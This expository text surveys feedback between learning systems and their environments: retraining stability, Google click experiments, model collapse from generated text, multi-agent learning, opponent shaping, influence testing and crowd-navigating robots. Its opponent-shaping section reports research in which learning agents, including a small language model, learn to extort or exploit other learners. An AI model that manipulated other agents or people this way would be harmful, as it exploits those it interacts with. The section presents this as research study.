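If two predictors are a distance of 1 apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βε. Because the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of θ, the lowest point of the loss moves by at most βε/γ, so retraining leaves the two predictors at most that far apart. When this ratio is below 1, each round brings them closer, and repeated retraining leads to the same predictor from any starting point. With a ratio of ½, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,024.

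Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is y × θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes y equal to εθ. If θ is positive, y is positive, and the best fit to the new data is θ = −1. This makes y negative, so the next best fit is θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, because the loss is a straight line in θ, with no curvature, and its lowest point moves to the opposite end of the range whenever its slope changes sign.

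Convergence alone doesn't guarantee low performative risk. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by 1, then every stable predictor lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. Stable predictors are therefore close to optimal ones when ε is small, but can be far from them otherwise, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They look for conditions under which engineers can minimise performative risk directly. This is hard because performative risk can have several low points, or be shaped like a hump, even when the ordinary loss is shaped like a bowl. Engineers who improve the predictor in small steps may therefore stop at a poor one.

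### A stable signal under strong feedback

These guarantees cover only weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the predictor's influence is strong, and uses predicted watch time on a video platform as an example. Part of a video's watch time depends on a stable signal s, such as the video's quality. The rest depends on the deployed prediction f, because the platform gives a more prominent place to videos with higher predictions. The mean outcome is as + bf. A predictor trained with squared error learns the mean, so the next prediction is

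$$f_{t+1}=a\,s+b\,f_t$$

The only fixed point is as/(1 − b), provided that b is not 1, and each round multiplies the distance from it by b. With s = 1, a = 1 and a first prediction of 0, retraining gives:

| Round | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = 1.5 | b = 1.5 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 4.75 | 1.156 |
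| 4 | 1.875 | 0.625 | 8.125 | 1.367 |
| Limit | 2 | ⅔ | none | 2 |

With b = 0.5, the prediction is partly self-fulfilling and climbs to 2, twice what the signal alone would produce. With b = −0.5, it is partly self-defeating and swings above and below ⅔ in ever smaller steps. With b = 1.5, each extra minute of predicted watch time adds a minute and a half of actual watch time, so the predictions grow without limit. On a real platform, something would eventually stop the growth, because viewers have only 24 hours in a day. This case still has a fixed point at −2, but retraining moves the predictions away from it, and watch time can't be negative.

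The last column shows the effect of adding a penalty d × f² to the squared error, which discourages large predictions. The best fit is then the mean outcome divided by 1 + d:

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{a\,s+b\,f_t}{1+d}$$

With d = 1 and b = 1.5, each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.75 instead of 1.5, and the prediction settles at 2. In the terms of the convergence theorem, the penalty adds curvature to the loss, which widens the range of b for which retraining converges from between −1 and 1 to between −(1 + d) and 1 + d.

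The new fixed point has the wrong scale. The signal is 1 and the prediction is 2, but the mean outcome under that prediction is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, so the predictor underestimates watch time by half. It is also not performatively stable for the original squared error, because refitting without the penalty would change the prediction to 4. It does recover the signal's direction, meaning the relative sizes of different videos' signals. A video with a signal of 2 gets a prediction of 4, and one with a signal of 3 gets 6. This may be enough for a platform that only needs to rank videos.

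Hardt concludes that the ranking of alternatives by their stable signals survives retraining, but this holds only if b is about the same for every video. b could differ if prominent placement does more for some kinds of video than for others. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and b = 1.5, while video B has a signal of 1.5 and b = 0.5. By Hardt's formula for unequal effects, with d = 1, the prediction for A settles at 1/(2 − 1.5) = 2 and the prediction for B at 1.5/(2 − 0.5) = 1, so the better video ends up with the lower prediction.

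The platform can recover the missing scale by tracking how its predictions change. In the last column, the first two steps are 0.5 and 0.375. Their ratio is 0.75, which must equal b/(1 + d), so b = 1.5. Given b, the platform can work out that the signal contributes 1. It needs data from at least two different predictions. If the platform only deployed a prediction of 2 and saw an average of 4, it couldn't distinguish a signal of 1 with strong feedback from a signal of 4 with none. The method also assumes that the signal and b stay constant between rounds.

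### How strongly a search engine moves clicks

How strong the feedback is depends partly on who makes the prediction. A traffic forecast that reaches most of a city's drivers will change traffic more than one that reaches a few hundred. Researchers measure this influence as *performative power*, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by acting differently. For a search engine that now uses arrangement a₀ for its results and could use any arrangement a in a set A, it is

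$$P=\max_{a\in A}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E\,\big|z_{a_0}(q)-z_a(q)\big|$$

where Q is a set of searches and z(q) describes what the user does after search q, for instance whether they click on a given result.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, estimated a lower bound on this quantity for Google without the company's help. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it, usually within about 40 milliseconds. For each search, the extension randomly picked one of several arrangements, such as swapping the first two results, and recorded the position of each click but not the search itself. Repeated searches got the same arrangement so that users wouldn't notice the changes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks. The researchers dropped each participant's first four days, in case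 awareness of the experiment affected their behavior, and clicks on pages that the extension couldn't read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a loss of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 points. The European Commission had accused Google of demoting rival shopping services while displaying its own in eye-catching boxes, and fined it €2.42 billion in 2017. The experiment also covered this combination. On pages where a shopping box normally appeared, demotion by one place together with ads and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%. Only 3.2% of the recorded clicks came from such pages, so this figure is less certain than the others.

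Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that retrained on these clicks without correcting for position would therefore tend to confirm its existing order. But Google's own first choice received more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there, which suggests that users were responding to relevance as well as position.

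The researchers had personally contacted the participants, who may therefore not be typical users. But the extension assigned arrangements at random, so the difference in clicks is good evidence that the arrangement affected what this group clicked. The Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a demotion by two places. The researchers measured only immediate clicks and assumed that rearranging one search didn't affect behaviour in the next. Their results don't show whether months of a different ranking would change what people search for or which sites they trust.

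### Language models trained on generated text

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. People use such models to write, some of the writing ends up online, and developers collect it to train later models. Developers also use models to generate training text, because they need more than people have written. Either way, a model's predictions become training data for later models. This can lead to *model collapse*, which *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) defines as a progressive loss of performance and diversity in models that train repeatedly on their own output.

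Collapse begins with the loss of rare information. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If a new model then trains only on those sentences, it cannot learn the fact, and neither can its successors. A larger sample protects this fact for longer, but rarer facts can still be lost. This fits the findings, brought together in *SynthSentry* (2026), that retraining cuts off the rare end of the distribution instead of weakening everything evenly, and that language models remain fluent while becoming less accurate about facts.

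*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train on nothing but generated data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. Hardt's calculations help to explain the second point. They leave out sampling noise by assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. Under those assumptions, a model that trains only on its own output simply reproduces itself, errors included. If each round's training text contains a share λ of text from the latest model and a share 1 − λ of fresh real text, the model's error shrinks by a factor of λ each time:

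$$P_{t+1}-P^{*}=\lambda\,(P_t-P^{*})$$

Here P* is the true distribution of the next word and P_t is the model's. With 20% real text, about 11% of the initial error remains after ten rounds.

The error still vanishes eventually if the share of real text falls towards zero slowly enough, as in ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, but if the share halves every round, from ½ to ¼ to ⅛, about 29% of the error remains permanently. Real training also involves sampling noise and imperfect fitting, so a falling share is riskier than the formula implies. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests this kind of decline by lowering the share of real data from 100% to 15% over six stages and counting how many rounds a model lasts before its performance drops below a set level.

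Developers could also keep all their old data and add generated text to it. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some studies find that the error then levels off, while others find that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, or that keeping the old data only delays collapse.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as success. Suppose a model learns a single frequency from batches of 1,000 sentences, and only the first batch is real. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds sampling noise, and after 100 rounds the variance of the model's estimate is about 95 times what it was after the first. If the developers keep every batch, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the pool when it arrives, so it adds only 1/k² as much variance as the first. The sum 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + … is about 1.64, so the variance never exceeds about 1.64 times its first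 value. If success means keeping the variance bounded, then keeping the old data prevents collapse. But 100 batches of real text would have reduced the variance to a hundredth of its first value, so the developers have gained nothing from the 99 extra batches. A researcher who expects more data to produce a better model could reasonably call that a failure.

Keeping all the earlier text in the training data also slows the correction of old mistakes. Suppose a model starts out with errors, and each round adds new text, 20% of it real and 80% generated by the latest model. In Hardt's noise-free calculation, the error then falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.2, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds. Training each new model only on the latest text, in the same proportions, would reduce the error tenfold in about ten rounds, but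 rare facts would lose the protection that the old data give them.

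## How other learners adapt to the agent

The retraining calculations assumed that people's reaction to a given prediction stays the same from one round to the next. This assumption fails for other learners, because experience changes how they react. For the video site, these learners include its rivals' recommenders.

### One agent's personal environment

Suppose two rival sites each choose what to promote every evening, and site 1's watch time depends on both choices. To site 1, the rival is one more part of the environment. Write μ for the probability of a percept e given both sites' actions, and π₂(b | h) for the probability that the rival chooses action b after history h, which for simplicity both sites can see. Site 1's *personal environment* is then

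$$\mu_1(e\mid h,a)=\sum_b \pi_2(b\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid h,a,b)$$

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define non-stationarity in games to mean that an agent's expected return can change because others update their policies, even if its own policy and the rules of the game stay fixed. Suppose a football match brings site 1 an average of 30 minutes per viewer when the rival shows something else, and 10 minutes when the rival shows the match too. If the rival shows football on 20% of evenings, site 1 can expect 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 minutes per viewer. If the rival learns to show it on 80% of evenings, site 1 can expect only 14, although its viewers and policy are the same.

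The rival may have changed for its own reasons, for instance because its own viewers turned out to like football. It would then have made the same change without site 1, and site 1 only needs to adapt to it. But the rival may instead have switched because site 1's football evenings were drawing its viewers away. In that case, site 1's choice tonight affects what it will face next month, so tonight's watch time no longer fully measures how good the choice was.

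Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) make a similar distinction in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. An *oblivious* opponent may change the payoffs from round to round, but the agent's payoff in each round depends only on its action in that round. If the opponent is *adaptive*, the payoff can also depend on the agent's earlier actions.

### What independent learners lose

An independent or "naive" learner treats everyone else as part of a stationary environment. The game of matching pennies shows what can go wrong. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the opponent if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the players take turns to switch to whatever would have beaten the other's last move:

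| Step | Matcher | Opponent | Matcher's payoff | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | +1 | Opponent switches to tails |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | −1 | Matcher switches to tails |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | +1 | Opponent switches to heads |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | −1 | Matcher switches to heads |

The players are then back at step 1. If the matcher averages its payoffs over many cycles, it will estimate that heads and tails are both worth 0, even though at every step one of them is worth +1 and the other −1.

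Learning in small steps doesn't help. Let x be the matcher's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and y the same for the opponent. The matcher's expected payoff is xy and the opponent's is −xy. If each player moves a small distance η in the direction that improves its own payoff, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\,x_t$$

The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players choose at random. Each update multiplies the squared distance from it, x² + y², by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 updates, and each circle takes them 37% further from it, until they reach the limits of −1 and 1. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran a repeated version of the game 50 times with naive learners. None of the runs ended at the equilibrium, and most strategies became almost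 deterministic, which made them easy to exploit.

Proofs that a single learner's estimates converge usually assume a stationary environment. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, also give a common requirement for the learning rate α, the weight that an agent puts on its newest experience:

$$\sum_{t}\alpha_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_{t}\alpha_t^2<\infty$$

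The rate 1/t meets both conditions and makes the estimate a plain average of all payoffs so far. But suppose an action pays +1 for 1,000 rounds and then −1, because the other players have adapted. If the agent keeps taking it, the average stays positive for almost another 1,000 rounds. With a constant rate of 0.1, the estimate turns negative after 7 rounds. But a constant rate breaks the second condition, so the estimate would keep fluctuating even in a stationary environment, with a standard deviation about 23% of that of a single payoff.

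Many programs also store past experience and retrain on random samples of it. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two cooperating agents for a million steps and changed their task halfway through. The agents' memory could hold a million steps, so 100,000 steps after the change, five-sixths of the stored experience still came from the old task.

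The researchers wanted to detect such changes from the agents' rewards alone. Their detector smooths the rewards and flags bursts of variation. It detected a change in the reward rule after 251 episodes and raised about 11 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change. A simpler detector took 104 episodes but raised about 298 false alarms. These figures are averages over three runs. The researchers changed the rule all at once, whereas other learners often change gradually, which is probably harder to detect.

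### Regret against an opponent that reacts

Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to limit *regret* even if payoffs change arbitrarily from round to round. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best single action would have earned. It can be a poor measure of success against an opponent that reacts, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting always earns a player more, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

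Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If the agent always defects, it earns 5 once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 104. To compute its regret, we hold the opponent's moves fixed: one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Always cooperating against those moves would have earned 3, so defecting was the best single action and the regret is zero. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 300.

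Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which lets the opponent react to the alternative. If $r_t$ is the payoff in round t as a function of all the agent's actions so far, the two measures are

$$\text{regret}=\max_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)-r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\big]$$

$$\text{policy regret}=\max_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(y,\dots,y)-r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\big]$$

| Agent's strategy | Earnings | Regret | Policy regret |
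|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The cooperator has a regret of 200 because defecting against 100 fixed cooperations would have earned 500. By ordinary regret, the better strategy is therefore the one that earns about a third as much. Ordinary regret doesn't account for how the agent's earlier actions affect the opponent's later ones. As Arora and colleagues point out, an algorithm can even achieve low regret by provoking reactions that make every alternative look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an algorithm with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The second row of the table shows that it need not.

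No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. For example, an opponent could withhold all later payoffs if the agent's first move is the one the agent was most likely to make. The agent can't know this in advance, and it can't undo the move.

Guarantees are possible if the opponent has a limited memory. Arora and colleagues repeat each action for a block of rounds and give the learning algorithm only the block's average payoff. Tit-for-tat remembers one move, so its reaction shows up within the block. After a block of cooperation, ten more rounds of cooperation earn 30, while ten rounds of defection earn 5 + 9 = 14. After a block of defection, the totals are 27 and 10. Cooperation looks better in both cases, even though defection looks better in any single round.

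The agent learns more slowly as a result. For a standard algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, policy regret grows with that number to the power ⅔. Cutting the average regret per round tenfold then takes 1,000 times as many rounds, rather than 100 times as many.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

An agent that knows others are learning can also try to influence what they learn, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. The first such method was Foerster and colleagues' Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the step that a naive opponent would take next. Its own step is

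$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_1V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_2V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2$$

where δ and η are step sizes and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is the naive learner's step. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

In the matching pennies example, the second term adds −δηx to the matcher's step. If the matcher leans towards heads, the opponent will learn to play tails, so this term pulls the matcher back towards an even mix of the two. When both players use LOLA with δ = η = 0.1, each trip around the equilibrium brings them 27% closer to it, whereas without LOLA each trip takes them 37% further away. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the repeated game, LOLA agents played the equilibrium strategy 98.8% of the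 time.

In the researchers' version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Most LOLA agents had learned tit-for-tat, which surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The extra term helps explain this result, because an agent that cooperates only with a cooperator lets the other agent improve its own return by learning to cooperate.

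A LOLA agent also earns more than a naive learner when the two meet, −1.28 against −1.54. An agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA and planned accordingly gained nothing. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, while two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. These results cover only a small family of learning rules, and Foerster and colleagues expected that other methods could exploit LOLA.

A more basic objection is that each LOLA agent assumes the other is naive, which is false when two of them meet. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. One possible remedy is for each agent to assume that the other uses LOLA, then that the other assumes this too, and so on. In one simple game, six such levels reduced a measure of the inconsistency between what the agents assume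 about each other and how they actually learn from 0.08 to 0.000002 with a step size of 0.1, but increased it from 128 to 131,072 with a step size of 1.

Willi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to find a pair of learning rules that are each correct about the other. This worked for a wider range of step sizes, but the rules could still push agents away from stable outcomes of the game, as LOLA can. Researchers had wrongly blamed this fault on LOLA's inconsistency. The consistent rules also achieved nearly the best total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma without finding tit-for-tat. Meulemans and colleagues treat the underlying regress, in which each agent predicts the other's predictions, as a central problem for agents that predict themselves.

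### Shaping from experience

LOLA requires the other agent's parameters, or at least an estimate of them. Later methods treat the whole learning process as one long game, in which the shaper sees the other agent change and learns which behaviour leads to high reward in the long run. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried this with two copies of a small language model. The ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after 100 rounds, having played against five versions of its opponent.

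Two ordinary learners ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and each earned 1 per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent only 0.10, less than the opponent could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. In matching pennies, the shaper won almost every round. But shaping does not always hurt the other agent. In a game where both players do best by coordinating, a shaper raised both players' earnings from 1.30 to 3.96. The experiments used a single model with about two billion parameters and games with two possible moves, so they don't show whether larger models are easier or harder to shape, or what happens when agents can talk.

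Shaping can exploit a learner, yet two shapers end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation for this in stages. They first trained an agent against many fixed strategies, so that it learned to recognise its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They then trained a second agent against the first, and it learned to extort the first agent by exploiting this adaptation. When they trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

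The researchers then combined these stages. Agents played half their games against other learners and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which was which, and learned to cooperate. When the researchers revealed the opponent's identity or removed the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. This evidence comes only from the prisoner's dilemma.

Another approach builds reciprocity into the learning rule. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a formula called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage $A$ is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average behaviour. Agent i replaces its own advantage at time t with

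$$A^{*}_{i,t}=A_{i,t}+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_{i,k}\Big)A_{j,t}$$

where γ discounts time and β sets the strength of shaping. If recent play has gone well for agent i, the sum in brackets is positive and the agent favours actions that benefit the others. If it has gone badly, the agent favours actions that harm them.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, let a program discover the learning rule. After each match, the rule uses the agent's own payoffs and the moves it observed to adjust the agent's policy. After training, the rule needs no access to the opponent's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. It had the best average score in a tournament of five games, including against methods with more information. It also scored best when playing against itself, but this is weaker evidence that self-interest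 leads to cooperation, because when the rule played itself in training, Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs, which rewards cooperation directly.

### Testing who influences whom

Researchers who study a group of learners may want to know from a log whether one agent influenced another. A common measure is *transfer entropy*, which is how much agent Y's current action helps to predict agent X's next one, once X's own current action is known:

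$$T_{Y\to X}=I(X_{t+1};Y_t\mid X_t)$$

Researchers test whether a value is large enough to suggest influence by shuffling Y's actions many times and recomputing the value after each shuffle. If the original value exceeds about 95% of the shuffled ones, they report an influence.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this procedure on pairs of agents that could not have influenced each other, because they came from separate runs. The agents had spent 12,000 rounds learning either a social dilemma or a coordination game. As is usual, they began by acting at random and explored less over time, until the exploration rate levelled off at 2% after about 7,800 rounds. For each game, the researchers used 100 random seeds and tested 20 pairs per seed, with 200 shuffles per pair. The test should have reported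 an influence in about 5% of pairs, but it reported one in all 2,000 pairs from the social dilemma and 1,999 of 2,000 from the coordination game.

Two unconnected coins can produce the same error if their chances of landing heads change over the same period. Suppose each lands heads half the time in the first 6,000 tosses and 10% of the time in the next 6,000. They will land heads together about 1,560 times, with 1,500 in the first half and 60 in the second. Shuffling one coin's results across the whole series reduces the total to about 1,080, because each coin lands heads 30% of the time overall. The higher original count then looks like evidence of a connection. Giving each agent a different exploration schedule did not help. Even with a constant exploration rate, the test flagged 23.5% of pairs in the social dilemma, because learning itself changes how agents behave.

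Shuffling each half of the coin series separately would keep the total near 1,560 and remove the false alarm. Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend this remedy, with 32 blocks of 375 rounds. They compared it with dropping the first 8,000 rounds, and with adding the block number to what the measure treats as known. The table gives the share of unconnected pairs that each method flagged:

| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners per run | Coordination game, four learners per run |
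|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% (61 pairs) | 8.20% | 11.80% (236 pairs) |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Add the block number | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Of the three remedies, only shuffling within blocks kept false positives near or below 5% in both original experiments, but all three failed in the social dilemma with four learners.

The researchers also added real links of known strength to measure how often each test detected them, since a test that never detected anything would also avoid false positives. When one agent in the social dilemma copied the other's previous action 4% of the time, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, compared with 58% for adding the block number and 48.5% for dropping the early rounds. When the influence built up slowly over training, dropping the early rounds detected more links (57.5%) than shuffling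 within blocks (43%), because a slow influence looks much like the drift that the blocks are meant to cancel out. In a simulation, researchers can avoid this ambiguity by replacing one agent's policy, rerunning the game many times and checking whether the other agent learns something different.

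## How others respond to an agent before it acts

People respond to what they expect an agent to do, as well as to what it has already done. Pedestrians make way for someone walking towards them, and a driver who has heard that self-driving cars always brake may cut in front of the first one they see. An agent that leaves such responses out of its model can misjudge its options even if it predicts everything else correctly.

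### The freezing robot

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a busy cafeteria. It forecasts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. In a dense crowd it finds none, so it stops or takes a long detour along the wall. A person would keep walking, and the others would step aside. Trautman and Krause described the robot's failure in 2010 as the "freezing robot problem".

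Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot can freeze even with perfect forecasts of where each person would walk if it weren't there. The cause therefore can't only be uncertainty about where people will be, which grows with every second the robot looks ahead. Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so the best remaining path gets worse until none is acceptable. Even in a sparse crowd, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot to go all the way round them.

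Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together. Let $f_R$ be the robot's path, $f_1$ to $f_n$ the people's paths, and z the observations so far. The joint forecast is

$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\prod_{i}p(f_i\mid z_i)$$

where the product runs over the robot and all the people, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each $p(f_i\mid z_i)$ forecasts one path as if nobody else were present. The factor ψ is close to zero if any two paths come too near each other at the same moment, and close to 1 if they all stay well apart. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

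For example, suppose the robot meets two people walking side by side. Taken alone, the robot would go straight on with probability 0.9 and make a detour with probability 0.1. The pair would stay together with probability 0.8 and part with probability 0.2. Let ψ be 0.01 for a collision and 1 otherwise:

| Robot | Pair | Product | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Part | 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18 | 62.7% |
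| Detour | Stay together | 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08 | 27.9% |
| Detour | Part | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02 | 7.0% |
| Straight on | Stay together | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0072 | 2.5% |

The robot goes straight and expects the pair to part. A planner that first settled on the pair's most likely path, staying together, would make the detour. If the two people keep walking side by side as the robot approaches, the chance that they part might fall to 2%. The first two products then become 0.018 and 0.098, and the robot makes the detour.

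Trautman also considered forecasting how the crowd would respond to each path the robot might choose. He rejected this approach because it assumes everybody gives way to the robot whatever it does, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

### What happened in the cafeteria

Trautman first tested the joint planner on recordings of pedestrians in Zurich, giving it the same start and goal as a person who had walked through an oncoming crowd. Over ten runs, its paths averaged 370 pixels long, compared with 378 for the real pedestrians and 403 for a planner that ignored cooperation. But the people in the recordings had made room for a human and couldn't react to a robot, so the test showed only that the planner could predict the gap they would leave.

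In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a robot by sending it six metres across a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their first robot, a low base with a laptop and a camera, was nearly invisible to people in a crowd, so they gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

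The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The robot often crept along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough. The joint planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and a version that also modelled which food counters people were heading for was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. A simpler planner that only adjusted the robot's speed along a straight line was always safe, but the robot stopped moving when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre.

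These totals exaggerate the benefit, because the cooperative planners had more of their runs in sparse crowds. If all three planners had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowd densities, the formula from the kidney-stone example gives unsafe shares of about 63%, 42% and 32%. The last two figures are rough, since they rest on very few runs in the densest crowds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners that steered around people consistently failed. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how people behaved.

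Whether people make way for a robot may depend on the setting. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people built towers of blocks in a cramped workspace while a robot moved among them. The researchers tested the same controller with five ways of predicting people's movements, from ignoring people to planning human and robot paths jointly. The methods that assumed cooperation did no better than simpler ones, and people often didn't return the robot's cooperation. When the robot moved more efficiently, people were often less efficient and less comfortable.

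Engineers can also train a robot not to freeze, but it may then hit more people. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot the same penalty for running out of time as for hitting somebody. It ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of episodes, but its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% with five pedestrians to 17.4% with ten.

### When rewards depend on the policy

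People may respond to an agent before it has done anything, because they know its policy from its code, its reputation or meeting other copies of it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether its self-driving cars should drive carefully. Each day a test car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random. Other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving does better in the test.

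The company then puts thousands of careful cars on the road. Drivers learn that these cars never take risks and start to cut them off, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The randomised test correctly compared two actions while the cars' reputation stayed the same, but the company needed to know what would happen once drivers expected the cars to be careful.

Bell and colleagues call a setting of this kind a *Newcomblike decision process*. Its rewards and its changes of state may depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. In the notation of the first section, the environment becomes

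$$\mu(e_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k,\pi)$$

The definition doesn't require other people to respond rationally. This suits human drivers, who are unlikely to reason precisely about small risks of a crash.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to one-box. Causal and evidential decision theory, two accounts of rational choice, disagree about what the agent should do.

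In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random choice will turn out. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The expected payoffs are then

$$q(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,p,\qquad q(\text{two boxes})=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$$

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Average payoff of the policy |
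|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In every row, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing. A value-based learner estimates each action's payoff and shifts towards the action with the higher estimate. If it shifts in small steps, keeps its estimates up to date and starts from any policy that sometimes two-boxes, it moves down the table and ends with $1,000 per round instead of $1,000,000. Each step gains up to $1,000 from the choice of action and loses far more through the predictor's response, but the learner doesn't count that loss when it compares actions.

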